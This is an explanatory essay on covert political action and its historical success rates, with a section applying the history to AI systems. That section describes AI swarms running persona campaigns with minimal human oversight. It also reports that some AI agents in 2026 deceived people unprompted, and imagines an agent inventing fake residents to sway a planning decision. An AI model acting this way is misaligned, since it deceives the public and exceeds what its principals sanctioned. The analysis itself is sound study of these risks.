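# Covert influence operations and their lessons for AI systems that steer events deniably

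## What is covert political action, and how could an AI system carry it out?

Covert action is a government's attempt to influence conditions in another country while hiding, or refusing to acknowledge, its own role. States have done this for hundreds of years, and since the Second World War their intelligence services have done it professionally. They have paid foreign politicians, planted newspaper articles, run radio stations under false names and armed rebels. A related term, influence operation, covers any coordinated effort to change what people believe or do while hiding who is behind it. The sponsor of such an operation, the party it is run for, may be a government, a firm or a private person.

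AI systems now do part of this work. Language models write and translate text on request. AI agents are models that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, code or online accounts, and they can carry out whole tasks. In 2026, some AI agents deceived real people in pursuit of a goal, though no one had told them to. The history of covert action is relevant to how dangerous such systems are, whether anyone controls them, and whether outsiders can detect what they do.

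### What counts as covert action

Most scholars start from an American legal definition. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, defines covert action as activity of the United States government to influence "political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends that its role will not be "apparent or acknowledged publicly". An operation that newspapers expose the next morning still counts if its planners meant to hide the American role. Congress excluded intelligence gathering, traditional diplomacy and military activity, law enforcement, and routine support for the open work of other agencies. It also forbade covert action intended to influence politics, opinion or the media in the United States. The president must authorise each operation in a "finding", normally in writing, and report it to Congress.

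Covert action excludes intelligence gathering, which separates it from espionage. A spy who copies a draft treaty hopes nobody will notice, but a covert operator wants to change something, and people notice change. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) calls an operation clandestine if it conceals the activity itself and covert if it conceals the sponsor's identity. In an assassination, for example, someone visibly dies, so the most a government can hide is who arranged it, as Cormac and Aldrich observe in *Grey is the new black* (2018).

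In open propaganda, both the activity and its sponsor are public. Listeners to Voice of America, the American government's foreign broadcaster, could know who ran it. In December 1947, the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and defence policy, assigned covert psychological operations to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). It treated them as separate from open information work, though State Department records show that it wanted the two to be consistent.

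Researchers usually sort covert action into three types by degree of violence, as Cormac, Walton and Van Puyvelde (2021), in *What constitutes successful covert action?*, explain:

- Propaganda: during the Cold War both blocs ran "black" radio stations, which pretended to belong to someone else.
- Political action: in 1947 and 1948 the CIA secretly gave money to anti-Communist candidates in Italy and France, according to the reference site Today in Civil Liberties History.
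- Paramilitary action: in 1961 the CIA landed a force of Cuban exiles, whom it had trained, at the Bay of Pigs in an attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro.

Political action does not have to involve money. In August 1960 CIA planners proposed to remove Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister of the Congo, by arranging a vote of no confidence in the Congolese parliament. The plan is on record because the Church Committee, a select committee of the U.S. Senate, investigated the American intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Within weeks of the proposal, CIA officers were also planning to poison Lumumba, which shows how easily political action can overlap with other types of covert action.

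Other governments define the category differently. Soviet officials used the term "active measures", which covered both open and secret work. A single campaign could include an article in a state newspaper, a forged letter and a payment to a sympathetic journalist. Cormac and Aldrich think this mixture made active measures harder to define and to counter. French practitioners talk of clandestine rather than covert action, and their dedicated unit specialises in paramilitary work.

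### Fronts, go-betweens and the people who do not know

A sponsor needs intermediaries to stay hidden. The most familiar is the front organisation, a body that looks independent but that the sponsor secretly funds or directs. In the glossary to its 1976 final report, the U.S. Senate committee distinguished two commercial kinds. "Proprietaries" were companies that an intelligence service set up and controlled but that could do real business. "Notionals" existed only on paper, as the supposed employer of a person or sponsor of an activity. The committee also defined a "cut-out" as a person who stands between two members of an operation so that no one can observe them in contact.

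Some of the people in such a chain are witting, meaning they know they are working for a hidden sponsor, and others are unwitting. Suppose an intelligence service finances a foundation, and the foundation pays for a students' magazine. The foundation's director may know where the money comes from, while the magazine's editor believes it comes from a generous philanthropist. The editor cannot give away a secret he does not have, and he writes with a sincerity that a paid agent could not easily fake. However, the sponsor has only loose control, because it cannot send instructions to an editor who does not know it exists.

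### Plausible deniability

Plausible deniability lets the sponsor of an operation, or the sponsor's leader, credibly disclaim responsibility if someone discovers the operation. Cormac and Aldrich trace its classic form to NSC 10/2, a National Security Council directive issued on 18 June 1948. The State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs* quotes the directive's requirements. Planners had to keep American responsibility "not evident to unauthorized persons" and ensure that "if uncovered the US Government can plausibly disclaim any responsibility for them". The permitted activities ranged from propaganda and economic warfare to sabotage and help for guerrillas, but did not include espionage or fighting by recognised armed forces. The council had chosen the CIA for covert work partly because the agency controlled funds that it could spend without vouchers, which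 reduced the risk that a payment would come to light in Washington.

The phrase has since come to cover two kinds of protection. In the state version, a government denies any part in the operation. In the executive version, the government's part may come out, but the president or prime minister can still deny having known of it. Gregory Treverton, an early historian of covert action whom Cormac and Aldrich quote, combined the two when he described the hope that Washington could argue that "it, and failing that, at least the President, had not been involved".

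The U.S. Senate committee concluded in 1975 that deniability had first protected the state and that officials had later extended it to hide the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. The committee described how a group of senior officials approved operations on the president's behalf, acting as a "circuit breaker" between the CIA and the Oval Office. Subordinates left their superiors partly uninformed so that the superiors could honestly deny knowledge. People spoke about sensitive matters in euphemisms, and a president could hint at a wish without giving an order. But a president who received a report in such veiled language might not understand what his officials were telling him.

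State deniability hides a government's role from foreign governments, and many people can expose that role, including a journalist, a captured pilot, or the target country's counterintelligence service. Executive deniability hides a leader's role from the leader's own voters and legislature. Few people can expose it because few were present for the decision, which also makes it hard to reconcile with democracy.

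Cormac and Aldrich argue that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". They separate two things that the American definition runs together, whether the sponsor's role is apparent and whether the sponsor acknowledges it. Many well-known operations were apparent but unacknowledged, which they call implausibly deniable. American newspapers described the training camps for the Bay of Pigs before the landing. The operations in Laos, Angola and Afghanistan were too large to hide, and American senators toured the Afghan border to see a war that their government did not officially acknowledge supplying. By 1964 British officials distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which at worst nobody could prove Britain's hand, from "deniable" ones, in which there might be respectable evidence of it but ministers judged that they could deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations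 and get away with it. The operation in Yemen was deniable in this sense, and President Nasser of Egypt knew enough about it to send the men in charge a Christmas card.

Governments kept running covert operations that had become open secrets because these could still be useful. An open secret can show an opponent resolve without the pressure to escalate that an admission would put on both sides. It can also please an audience at home. Kennedy's approval rating, for example, rose to 82 per cent after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed. Duffield argues more generally, in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, that leaders use covert action to shape the stories about security threats that matter to the people who keep them in power. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) finds that investigators outside government have used public data to make most denials of Russian operations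 since the annexation of Crimea implausible, and that the loss of secrecy has given Moscow new ways to operate.

The argument that covert action is often an open secret is strongest for secret wars, because an army of 40,000 is much harder to hide than a bank transfer. Cormac and Aldrich accept that some operations are still secret, and nobody can count those. But they also point to influence work that was an open secret. A book describing the CIA's European programme, including its black propaganda, was on sale in 1953.

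### Three arrangements of AI and sponsor

All three types need people to do the work, and each of those people knows something about the operation. An AI system changes this in ways that depend on how much its sponsor decides.

Human operators can use AI as a tool. They choose the target, the message and the timing, and a model writes the posts, translates them or makes the pictures. As in older operations, the operators know about the operation and the audience doesn't, but fewer operators are needed. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that ran a covert campaign on Twitter in 2016, as its example of the older, human-driven approach, whose cost and pace depended on its staff. Each writer a model replaces is one fewer person who might talk to a reporter. But if the model runs on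 its developer's servers, the developer may be able to see what the operators ask for, and so may hold evidence of the operation. The developer can't see those requests if the operators download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

A sponsor can also use AI as a delegate, setting a broad goal, such as lowering turnout in one province, and leaving the choice of means to the system. Schroeder and colleagues give the fullest description of such a delegate, the AI swarm. They define it as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to the responses they get, need minimal human oversight, and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of personas. Schroeder and colleagues present much of this as a projection from current capabilities.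 The sponsor of such a campaign would know its goal and that it existed, but perhaps no one, including the sponsor, would know which falsehoods had reached which people.

The sponsor's ignorance resembles the executive version of plausible deniability. But Cold War subordinates had to withhold what they knew to keep a president uninformed, whereas a sponsor who delegates to a swarm of AI agents stays uninformed unless they try to find out. The subordinates of 1960 could also testify, and some did so under oath in 1975. For a swarm, the nearest substitute for testimony is its stored logs, if the sponsor kept any.

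In the remaining arrangement, an AI agent acts deceptively without being ordered to. For example, a property company might tell an agent to build local support for a planning application without specifying a method, and the agent might open accounts in the names of invented residents. "Deceptively" here means that the agent makes false statements that advance the goal, and implies nothing about what goes on inside the model. The company set the goal, but no one ordered the deception, and possibly no human knows about it until someone reads the agent's records. Real residents who argue with the invented ones cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. Even if a government had set the goal, the case would fit the American definition of covert action poorly, because no official intended to hide anything.

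If the company then denied having ordered the deception, it would be telling the truth. Leaders have long blamed exposed operations on "rogue elephants", subordinates who supposedly acted alone, and listeners have had good reason to doubt them. Once some AI agents do deceive people unprompted, the excuse becomes more believable, even when a sponsor planned the whole campaign. An investigator would need to establish whether any person chose concealment and whether a person approved the individual messages. If no one chose concealment, the agent acted without orders. If someone did, the AI was a tool if a person approved the messages and a delegate if no one did.

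### What the historical evidence consists of

Knowledge of past operations comes from declassified files, official inquiries, defectors and the datasets that scholars have built from these sources. Governments release the files late. The CIA (1994) printed NSC 10/2 in a volume of Truman-era papers 46 years after the National Security Council issued it. According to the State Department, the official series of American diplomatic documents for the same presidency originally contained only "scattered bits" of the intelligence record.

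Inquiries can speed up disclosure. For its report on assassination plots, the U.S. Senate committee took more than 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from over 75 witnesses and obtained raw files from the agencies and the White House. But it could not get the working papers of the CIA's own internal study of the plots, which the agency had destroyed in 1967. The documents in the National Security Archive's *Church Committee Faced White House Attempts to Curb CIA Probe* record the struggle over access. The committee published its findings on assassination despite what the Archive calls "intense pressure" from President Ford's staff.

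Much of the evidence on the Soviet side comes from defectors such as Ladislav Bittman, a former disinformation officer who admitted that people in his field had no reliable way to measure the effects of their work. Datasets include Lindsey O'Rourke's on American attempts at covert regime change during the Cold War and Dov Levin's on foreign interventions in elections.

American cases dominate this material, which is also biased because it leaves out operations that no one ever discovered. Cormac and colleagues think the American slant has also shaped the concepts scholars use, leading them to make too much of plausible deniability, divide open from secret work too sharply, and picture operations as separate events with a clear beginning and end. Archives from the former Soviet bloc have corrected the picture in places. Cormac and Aldrich report from these archives that Soviet intelligence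 knew at the time about many Western operations that their sponsors believed were secret.

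## How often did covert operations achieve their aims?

Between 1947 and 1989 the United States made 64 known covert attempts to replace a foreign government, and in 25 of them the side it backed took power. These figures come from O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018), which lists 45 more covert attempts than the largest earlier academic study. The success rate averaged 39 per cent but varied widely by target and method. Secret help in foreign elections, which researchers have also measured, seems to have moved votes by a few percentage points.

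### American attempts at regime change

O'Rourke worked from thousands of declassified documents, mostly from the CIA and the rest of the executive branch, and required at least three primary documents for each case. Her covert cases include assassination plots, coups, secret help for parties in elections and aid to armed rebels. She excluded secret aid that only kept a friendly ruler in place, such as the reported American support for the Saudi royal family. She also excluded the Greek coup of 1967 and the Argentine coup of 1976, which people often blame on the CIA, because she found no active American role in planning or carrying them out.

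She counted campaigns against a country rather than single operations. The three coups that the United States encouraged in Guatemala in 1954 count as one case, and two decades of secret intervention in Italian elections count as another. She considered an attempt successful if the American-backed side took power, whatever happened afterwards. Her list has 66 covert entries, but Washington abandoned two, in Syria and Grenada, before carrying them out, leaving 64.

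She also sorted the attempts by purpose. "Offensive" attempts aimed to overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance. "Preventive" attempts aimed to stop a country from becoming a threat, usually by joining the Soviet camp. "Hegemonic" attempts aimed to keep countries in the Americas subordinate to the United States. The table shows the results for each purpose, counted from her list of cases, and for the three main methods.

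| Attempts, 1947–1989 | Number | American-backed side took power | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All overt | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| All covert | 64 | 25 | 39% |
| Covert, offensive | 23 | 3 | 13% |
| Covert, preventive | 24 | 12 | 50% |
| Covert, hegemonic | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Covert, armed dissidents | 35 | 4 | 11% |
| Covert, military coups | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| Covert, elections | 16 | 12 | 75% |

Open force appears to have worked much better than covert action, but six overt cases are too few to be sure. A 95 per cent interval gives roughly the range of underlying success rates that would fit the observed count. By Wilson's method, it runs from 28 to 51 per cent for covert attempts and from 30 to 90 per cent for overt ones, so the two intervals overlap heavily. If one of the four overt successes had failed, the overt rate would have dropped to 50 per cent. If secrecy made no difference and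 the 29 successes fell at random among all 70 attempts, the six overt attempts would include four or more successes about 19 per cent of the time.

The overt cases were also unusual. Four of the six overt attempts followed covert efforts that had failed. O'Rourke finds that American leaders used open force only when they expected a quick and decisive victory, as in Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989. Selecting cases this way would raise the success rate of open force even if openness itself gave no advantage.

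The success rate for covert operations depends on how attempts are counted. Fifteen of the 64 cases began in 1949 and 1950, most of them as parts of a single policy of "rolling back" Soviet power, and several were aimed at individual Soviet republics such as Estonia and Ukraine. All fifteen failed. Without them, the success rate rises to 25 out of 49, or 51 per cent. However, five of the successes were operations in Italy (twice), France, Japan and Chile that helped a ruling party keep winning elections, so success meant that the government did not change. Without those five, the rate falls to 20 out of 59, or 34 per cent. O'Rourke kept them partly because they count against her own conclusion that covert regime change usually fails.

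Another objection is that the best covert operations may still be secret. O'Rourke replies that American agencies' internal histories of their operations contain no successes missing from her list. One of these histories is the "Family Jewels", a CIA collection of its own potentially incriminating activities, which the government declassified in 2007. Several people who helped plan the operations also told her that the list was complete. She guesses that any missing cases are small failures. It would take 14 undiscovered successes and no undiscovered failures to raise the covert success rate to one half.

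### Which governments fell

Covert action worked best against weak states, democracies and American allies, according to O'Rourke's statistical analysis. The governments of Guatemala and the Dominican Republic fell easily, but neither country could threaten the United States. The first 18 offensive attempts, against the Soviet Union, China and other communist governments, all failed, and the United States had no offensive success until the Soviet army left Afghanistan in 1989.

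Much of the difference came from the strength of the local groups that Washington backed. Army officers planning a coup already had soldiers, and the parties that received election money already had voters, but most armed dissidents were much weaker than the governments they fought. Enough aid to close that gap would have exposed the sponsor, who had to choose between giving enough to win and staying hidden. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that the way American agencies planned operations together also helps to explain why so many failed.

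The groups most likely to win with American help were also the most likely to win without it. Twelve of the 25 covert successes were election campaigns, and O'Rourke notes that many of the winning parties were ahead in the polls before the United States stepped in. Without the election cases, the success rate falls to 13 out of 48, or 27 per cent. Some of the successful coups might also have happened without American encouragement. The success rate therefore overstates how much covert action changed, because every victory by the side Washington favoured counts as an American success.

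The 39 per cent figure is also a poor guide to how a new operation would fare. A president trying to bring down a well-defended enemy in 1960 faced far worse odds. The odds were better for a president helping a popular party win an election in an allied country, but he had less need to act. A change of leader also did not always bring the change of policy that Washington wanted.

### Why leaders kept trying

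Several reviewers of O'Rourke's book were puzzled that American leaders kept choosing a method that usually failed. In *Roundtable 13-3*, a published debate with her, Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021) asked why a government that weighed advantages and disadvantages would do this. Ryan Grauer pointed out that only four of the 19 covert attempts that the United States began and finished between 1947 and 1958 succeeded. It then began three more offensive attempts between 1958 and 1961, again relying on dissident groups, and all three failed. In the last decade of the Cold War it began another 16 covert attempts. Six succeeded, and nine of the 16 again involved support for dissidents.

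Grauer considered whether officials had expected operations to be easier in Africa and Asia than in Europe. He found this unconvincing, because they should have learned otherwise from early failures in China, North Korea and Indonesia. Another reviewer, Jenna Jordan, asked why leaders would accept even small losses for an operation that would probably fail.

In her reply to Rovner and colleagues, O'Rourke offered three reasons, though she said she had not set out to answer the question in her book. The main one is that leaders believed secrecy moderately reduced the chance of success but greatly reduced what they stood to lose. The United States was rich enough to afford many failures, and most of the danger fell on the foreigners it backed. Covert action also let a president respond to a threat without sending troops or looking weak. Finally, small operations tended to grow. Once an operation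 had staff, allies and deadlines, people who wanted to end it had to justify themselves to those who wanted to continue.

An example with invented values shows how the gamble could make sense. Suppose a president values replacing a hostile government at 100 units, and the downsides amount to 10 units for a covert attempt and 60 for an open invasion. With a 39 per cent chance of success, the covert attempt gains 29 units on average (39 minus 10). The invasion, with a 67 per cent chance, gains only 7. Even arming dissidents, which has an 11 per cent success rate, would gain 1 unit. If each covert attempt also did 5 units of later harm to the sponsor, arming dissidents would lose 4 units on average, but a covert attempt with average odds would still gain 24.

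The argument therefore depends on whether leaders judged the downsides correctly, and O'Rourke thinks they did not. Planners worked with poor intelligence and believed allies who exaggerated their own support. Joshua Rovner, who introduced the debate, suggested that deniability also made leaders more willing to try operations that were unlikely to succeed. A president who expects to escape blame for a failure has less to lose from it than the country does.

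Ignorance of the odds does not fully explain why leaders approve covert operations. President Obama secretly armed Syrian rebels although he was openly sceptical of such operations and analysts had briefed him on their low success rate. Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, puts more weight on political pressure to act. Opponents and the press criticise leaders who do nothing, so even a cautious president may prefer a small secret operation with poor odds to visible inaction.

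Jon Lindsay, the third reviewer, applied the argument to new technology. He reasoned that if interference becomes cheaper, more states will try it, including some that care too little about the result to follow through. He expected "more attempts at influence yet less influence". On this view, AI could increase the number of covert campaigns while lowering their average success rate.

### Foreign help in elections

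Election help was the most successful method on O'Rourke's list, but winning is a crude measure when the favoured party might have won anyway. A better measure is how many votes the help added. Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016) was the first paper to estimate this statistically across many countries. He found 117 cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately tried to help or hurt one side in another country's national election. They intervened in about one in nine of the 938 competitive elections he identified. Their methods included campaign money, forged documents, and public promises or threats about foreign aid.

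Nearly two-thirds of the interventions were covert. Levin classed an intervention as covert if the average voter did not know about it or did not know it had anything to do with the election. American law instead defines covert action by what the sponsor intended.

To estimate the effect, Levin used a standard statistical model to predict the vote share of the party in power from its previous result, economic growth, the number of competing parties and similar factors. He had enough data for 698 elections in 121 countries. The model also included a variable set to 1 if a foreign power had helped the party in power, −1 if it had helped a challenger, and 0 if it had not intervened. The model estimates how many percentage points of vote share were associated with foreign help, on average.

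The estimate was 3.19 points in his main model, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.8 to 5.6. It stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 in most of his checks, which included leaving out elections with significant fraud and using a different model of voting.

A shift of about three points can decide a close election. If a candidate leads by 52 per cent to 48 in a two-candidate race and three points move to the opponent, the result becomes 49 to 51. Each vote that changes sides counts twice in the margin, so a shift of this size can reverse a lead of up to about six points. Levin calculated that it would have changed the winner in seven of the 14 American presidential elections from 1960 onwards, assuming that it also occurred in the decisive states. A shift of 0.8 points, the low end of his interval, would reverse only leads of less than 1.6 points.

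Levin also used his estimates of the average effect of foreign intervention to calculate how it would have changed particular elections. In West Germany in 1972, Willy Brandt's Social Democrats won 230 seats to their main rivals' 225. Without Soviet help, Levin estimates, they would have lost by 216 to 236. In India in 1977, he estimates that secret Soviet help saved about 11 seats for Indira Gandhi's Congress party, which still lost more than 150. He did not separately measure the effect of Soviet help in either election.

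Overt interventions appeared to work better than covert ones, adding 5.4 points on average compared with 2.3. Levin's *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* gives the Yugoslav election of 2000 as an example. A few days before the vote, the United States publicly promised to lift its sanctions if President Slobodan Milošević lost. A promise like that can reach every voter, whereas a secret sponsor has to limit its spending to avoid notice.

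The evidence that open help works better than covert help is less firm than the two averages suggest. The estimates in Levin's main model differ by 3.2 points, but if they are treated as independent, the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from about −2 to 8. The interval for covert help alone runs from about −0.5 to 5 points, so the model does not rule out that covert help had no effect. When Levin compared only elections held in similar conditions, the covert estimate rose to 3.2 points and its interval no longer included zero.

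Interveners also chose their method to suit the country, with advice from the party they were helping. In Thailand in 1969, the favoured side insisted on secrecy and told the Americans that a leak would destroy it. In West Germany in 1953, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pressed Washington for open support. If interveners acted openly mainly where voters would welcome it, part of the apparent advantage of openness came from friendlier voters, and open support might have been disastrous in Thailand.

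Levin and O'Rourke disagree about who received help. O'Rourke thinks that many of the winning parties were already ahead. Levin argues that likely winners usually refuse foreign money, because it brings obligations and could cause a scandal, and that great powers do not waste it on hopeless candidates. In Venezuela in 1958, for example, a presidential candidate who was confident of winning turned down American help. Levin also compared elections held in similar conditions and found no sign that support for likely winners had produced his result.

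That comparison, however, could match elections only on measured factors such as economic growth. A foreign power may know things missing from the data, such as private poll results or a split among its opponents. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) similarly warns, in a note on Levin's later book, that it is extremely difficult to separate the effect of an intervention from everything else that influences voters. Both scholars could be partly right, since a party already ahead can still gain three points from foreign help.

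### Chile in 1964 and 1970

The CIA tried to keep the Marxist Salvador Allende from winning the Chilean presidency in two successive elections. He lost the first and won the second. The Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report based on CIA documents and testimony, describes both campaigns.

In 1964 the CIA backed Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat, spending more than $2.6 million to support his election. The total was nearly $4 million including some 15 related projects between 1962 and 1964. The CIA paid slightly more than half the cost of Frei's campaign. American officials decided not to tell him, so the money passed through intermediaries without his knowledge.

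The money paid for polls, voter registration and organisers in villages and slums. It also paid for what the staff report calls a "scare campaign", with images of Soviet tanks and Cuban firing squads, aimed especially at women. In one week of June, a CIA-funded group broadcast 20 radio advertisements a day in Santiago and on 44 provincial stations, and by the end of the month it was also distributing 3,000 posters a day. The CIA also kept funding a rival candidate from the Radical Party, so that Frei would look like a moderate under attack from both the right and the left.

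Frei won about 57 per cent of the vote. A CIA study concluded that American help had given him a majority instead of a mere plurality (more votes than anyone else, but less than half). Even by the CIA's account, Frei would probably have come first without the help. If the study is right, the help added at least seven points to his share, about three times Levin's average for covert interventions. That is possible, because the CIA paid for so much of the campaign. But Frei also gained when the Conservative and Liberal parties, after a bad by-election result earlier that year, abandoned their own coalition's candidate and supported him to keep Allende out. The staff report does not contain enough information to separate the effect of their support from the effect of the CIA's help.

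The CIA also judged its work in the next two congressional elections relatively successful. In 1965 nine of the 22 candidates it supported won, and in 1969 ten of 12 did. The operations met their immediate goals, but over the same four years the Christian Democrats, the party Washington had chosen to hold back the left, fell from 43 to 31 per cent of the vote.

In 1970 American officials decided not to back any candidate and approved a "spoiling" campaign against Allende, on which the CIA spent between $800,000 and $1 million. The posters and broadcasts repeated the themes of 1964, and teams of painters had instructions to paint a slogan evoking communist firing squads on 2,000 walls. This time the CIA did little polling or local organising and gave no money directly to either of Allende's opponents. American companies provided about $700,000 to support one of them, the conservative former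 president Jorge Alessandri, and the CIA advised one company on how to pass on its share. The CIA estimated that Cuba gave Allende's campaign about $350,000, and the Soviet Union added an unknown amount.

Allende won 36.3 per cent of the vote, Alessandri 34.9 and the Christian Democrat Radomiro Tomic 27.8, so the campaign narrowly failed. Alessandri would have come first if slightly more than 0.7 per cent of voters had switched to him from Allende. The scare campaign may have had no effect, or it may have taken too few votes from Allende. Some of the voters it frightened may also have chosen Tomic, which would have helped Alessandri less than a direct switch. Because no candidate had a majority, the Chilean Congress had to choose between the top two. American attempts to influence that choice, and to provoke a military coup before it, also failed, and Allende took office in November.

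In 1964 the Chilean right had united behind Frei, whereas in 1970 Allende's opponents split their votes between two strong candidates. The change in American methods, from money and organisers to propaganda alone, may therefore not explain the different results. Chile also shows how much a success rate depends on what counts as one case. O'Rourke lists American action there from 1962 to 1973 as a single successful campaign. That period includes Frei's victory, Allende's victory and the 1973 coup that overthrew Allende, in which the Church Committee staff found no evidence of direct American involvement. Counting each election separately would give one success and one failure.

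### The Internet Research Agency in 2016

The CIA could see Chile's election results but not which voters had seen its posters. Social media make it partly possible to track who was exposed to a campaign. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 presidential campaign. They surveyed the users repeatedly and collected the posts that appeared in their feeds. This let them compare changes in each user's opinions with the number of posts from Russian accounts that the user might have seen.

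Eady and colleagues estimate that Russian posts could have reached at least 32 million American Twitter users in the eight months before the election. But one per cent of the people in the study, about 15 of them, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. The study's totals imply that the other 90 per cent had an average of about ten Russian posts each in their feeds over the eight months. Most exposure came through ordinary users who shared the posts, and few people followed the Russian accounts directly.

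The Russian posts were also far outnumbered. In the last month of the campaign, an average feed contained about four of them a day, compared with 35 posts from American politicians and 106 from national news organisations. Most of the Russian posts reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, the candidate the Russian campaign favoured. People who called themselves strong Republicans, the group most likely to vote for him, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

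Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in opinions, political polarisation or voting. Together with the exposure figures, this is good evidence that the tweets did not change the views or votes of large numbers of ordinary users.

The study does not rule out a small effect, and a small effect can decide a close election. Even a simple percentage from a random sample of 1,496 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, which is larger than Allende's lead in 1970. Surveying the same people repeatedly can detect smaller changes, but perhaps not a change of a few tenths of a point. The study also included only about 15 of the most exposed users, too few to show much about them.

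Exposure to the Russian posts was not random, either. If the people who saw many of them differed in some unmeasured way from those who saw few, that difference could have hidden an effect or created a false one. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a user's feed, but not which ones the user read. The study covered only Twitter, so it did not measure the effects of the agency's work on Facebook, the theft and release of Democratic Party emails by Russian military intelligence, or news coverage about any of these.

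The Twitter campaign also differed from most of the interventions that Levin studied. In an interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute, he described most of them as "inside jobs", which foreign powers coordinated with local politicians who knew the voters and could say what kind of help would work. In Chile, the CIA's money went to a party with its own candidate and members, and paid for organisers who could bring people to the polls. The Russian accounts on Twitter only posted messages, so their apparent failure is weak evidence about what secret money can do for a party that already has supporters.

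## How can anyone tell whether a covert campaign worked?

A covert campaign worked if people did something they would not have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise, so every claim of success depends on a guess about it. Researchers call this unobserved alternative the counterfactual. A chemist can approximate it by treating only one of two identical test tubes. But Major Kara Masick, a former assessor of American military information operations, points out in *Twelve (Mis)Steps from Sober Assessments* that no audience has an exact copy that was not exposed to the campaign.

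### Why effects are hard to isolate

Covert operators usually back parties, army officers or rebels who already want the same result, and some of them would have acted without foreign help. According to Cormac and colleagues, a guiding principle of the CIA is that covert action must build on conditions already present in the target country and accompany a wider diplomatic effort. Following this principle probably makes success more likely, but it also makes the cause of success harder to identify. Before the Italian election of 1948, the CIA secretly funded the Christian Democrats and spread forged documents. Meanwhile, Washington was openly supporting Italy through the Marshall Plan and trying to link future aid to a communist defeat. The Christian Democrats won, but their victory does not show how much of the margin, if any, came from the secret work.

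Outside events can also produce the change that an operator wants. The share of French people with a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union rose from 25 per cent in 1964 to 35 per cent two years later. Favourable opinions of the United States fell from 52 per cent in 1964 to 22 per cent at the start of 1967. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was running operations in France at the time and could have cited these polls as proof of success, but the United States was also fighting in Vietnam. The historian Christopher Andrew, quoted in *Cause for concern* (Hoyle and Šlerka, 2024), thought the KGB's influence on French opinion was "doubtless not decisive".

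Vague goals make it even harder to tell whether a covert campaign worked. In April 1980 President Carter signed a finding that authorised covert action aimed at "resisting Cuban supported … subversive and terrorist activities in Honduras". Cormac and colleagues ask how much resisting would have counted as success. Other declassified papers on the operation mention intercepting arms passing through Honduras and keeping guerrillas from establishing themselves there, but they do not rank these tasks or set a target for either. An official could therefore have claimed success for stopping one lorryload of rifles, even if critics could point to others that got through.

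Whoever controls the messages can use experiments to measure part of their effect. *Maps Without Destinations?* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 American elections, which found that messages involving users' friends could affect voting. Investigators of a hostile campaign cannot run such an experiment because they do not control who sees the messages. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who wrote a book on Russian interference in 2016, concluded that its effect was impossible to quantify without continuous polling in the three decisive states, linked to what voters there had seen. Even then, according to The Moscow Times (2019), she thought it would be hard to find a control group that the Russian messages had not reached.

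Masick suggests a cheaper method, in which operators put a distinctive phrase or image into their messages and track where it appears. They then list the possible causes of any change in behaviour and judge which is most likely. Tracking can show that a message spread, but operators still need that judgement to tell whether it changed anyone's behaviour.

### Success as a label

Cormac and colleagues conclude that success is a label observers attach to an operation. They define a covert action as successful when influential observers judge that it met its goals, that judgement lasts, and few people criticise its methods or political consequences. Observers may therefore disagree because one looks at the result, another at whether officials followed proper procedure, and another at the damage to the sponsor's reputation.

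Cormac and colleagues' main example is the CIA's "golden age", from its founding in 1947 to the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The period's reputation rests largely on the Italian election and on the coups in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Newspapers were using the phrase by the 1960s, and scholars and CIA veterans later adopted it. Yet the CIA's own historians, who can see all the records, still disagree about whether the agency affected the Italian result. Cormac and colleagues quote the historian David Shimer, who says that people in Washington needed no proof because America's preferred party had won.

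The label lasted partly because neither the CIA, its critics nor the Italian left had much reason to argue that the operation had made no difference. CIA officers could say that they had saved Italian democracy, their critics could denounce a powerful villain, and the Italian left could blame foreign interference for a series of election defeats.

The usual alternative is to compare what happened with what the sponsor wanted, as O'Rourke did in her study of regime change. Cormac and colleagues object that aims are often unclear and change over time, and that simply dividing campaigns into successes and failures hides too much. They think the 39 per cent success rate people quote from her book gives a misplaced sense of certainty. Her list of cases partly supports their view, since the rate changes considerably depending on which cases are included.

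Comparing outcomes with aims is still the better way to identify failures. The American attempts of 1949 and 1950 all left the target governments in power, so they failed however they were later described. The method is less reliable for successes, because the favoured side might have won anyway. The 39 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the known attempts caused the result.

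Treating success as a label is more useful for explaining what governments did next than for judging whether an operation caused the outcome. Officials who believed that the CIA had won the Italian election were more willing to approve larger operations, whether or not the belief was true. But if the CIA's money had never reached Italy and everyone still believed that it had decided the election, the operation would count as a success under this definition. Cormac and colleagues need a separate idea of real effects when they argue that observers have exaggerated the CIA's power.

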